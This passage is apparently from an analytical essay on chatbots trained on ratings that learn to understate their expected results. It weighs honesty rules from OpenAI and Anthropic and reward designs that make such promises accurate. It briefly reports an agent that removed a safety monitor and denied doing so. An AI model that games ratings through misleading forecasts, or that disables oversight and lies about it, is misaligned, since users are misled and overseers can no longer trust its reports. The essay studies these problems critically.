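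TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version of the rulebook that told models not to lie, including "by omitting important context". That would cover a chatbot that lists its failures accurately but never mentions its successes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also has a red line against using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines did not change in 2026. Habitual modesty probably isn't manipulation in this sense, unless a company used it deliberately to make people easier to please.

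The rules against flattery don't help much against understatement. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Someone who hopes for an 8 doesn't want to hear that she will get a 3, so understatement can look like the opposite of flattery. False modesty seems to be a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance in such cases.

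The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is more explicit. It rules out white lies, as well as false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. It says the model should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, should not hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, and should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument.

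A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week before the update the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If a company's rules favour honest forecasts but its training rewards low ones, the model may well give low ones.

### Accurate promises

A fourth option is to aim to give users accurate expectations. If the system tells Ana to expect the 6 that it will deliver, she will have no gain or loss and will rate it 6. Option B would get a 5 if it also came with an accurate promise. A learner that respects the ratings and one that corrects them would both choose the 6, so for results that the system can predict, a developer would not have to decide whether disappointment is a real loss.

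This means choosing accurate expectations as the privileged state in Carroll and colleagues' table. They object to privileged states in general because somebody has to decide which one is correct. That is less of a problem for expectations than for tastes or values, because results show whether a forecast was right. The developer still has to judge that accuracy matters more than pleasant surprises, but most people would probably agree if asked in advance.

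Ratings alone will not produce accurate promises, since they reward a low promise whenever it pleases people more than it lowers their opinion of the result. The developer could add a penalty for the gap between the promise and an independent score of the result. If promising d points less than it delivers raises the chatbot's rating by d, and the penalty is k times the square of the gap, the learner maximises d − kd² and still understates by 1/(2k) points, which is half a point when k = 1. If the penalty instead subtracts more than one point for each point of the gap, understating never raises the score. Option B would then score at most 7 − 2 = 5, no more than it would get by promising a 5.

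This requires an independent score, for example from expert judges. A developer with such scores would still need ratings, because judges can check whether a recipe works but not whether Ana likes garlic. Another approach is to use a separate forecasting model, trained only on accuracy, which could tell people what to expect while the chatbot trained on ratings writes the answer. The chatbot might still lower expectations through its tone, but it would have less opportunity to do so.

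Accurate expectations have to cover the risk of a bad outcome as well as the average. If a chatbot gets one question in five wrong, telling users that its answers are usually good will leave some of them badly disappointed. Constantly reminding them that it can make mistakes doesn't help them judge whether it is likely to be wrong about the question they have just asked.

### When the result is uncertain

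Even when expectations are accurate, respecting ratings and correcting them can lead to different choices. Suppose the chatbot can write an ambitious answer, which has an even chance of being an 8 or a 4, or a safe one that is certain to be a 5.5. It describes both accurately, and Ana gets used to whichever one it chooses. As shown earlier, loss aversion lowers the average value of the ambitious answer to 5, so a learner that respects her ratings chooses the safe one. A learner that corrects them uses the average result, 6, and chooses the ambitious one.

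Anyone who gives gain–loss utility a weight of π values the ambitious answer at 6 − π, and so prefers it only when π is below 0.5. Over 100 questions, the learner that respects ratings would give up about 50 points of quality to spare Ana about 50 failures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether good answers make up for bad ones. In legal advice they may not, but there a value of 4 is probably too high for a wrong answer, and a corrected learner with accurate values would be cautious too.

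The disagreement also depends on timing. Suppose Ana already expects a 6 before the chatbot mentions either option, and her reference point doesn't move in the few seconds before the answer arrives. The safe answer is then half a point short and gets 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. The ambitious one gets 10 or 0, an average of 5. Both learners choose the ambitious answer. So for quick replies, where expectations have no time to adjust, the respecting and correcting learners may agree. They are more likely to disagree about choices that people live with for a while, such as a plan for a month-long project.

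A learner would also need a lot of data to discover Ana's preference from her ratings. Ratings that jump between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5, so it would take about 400 ambitious answers to distinguish a half-point difference from chance. By then her expectations would probably have changed.

Asking Ana would be quicker. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the October 2026 Spec under which the model can raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. The chatbot could offer Ana a safe answer or a riskier one, with the odds of each. She might still choose based on an exaggerated idea of how much a failure would bother her. If the chatbot had evidence from her earlier ratings that her disappointments pass quickly, it could tell her that too, and then let her choose.
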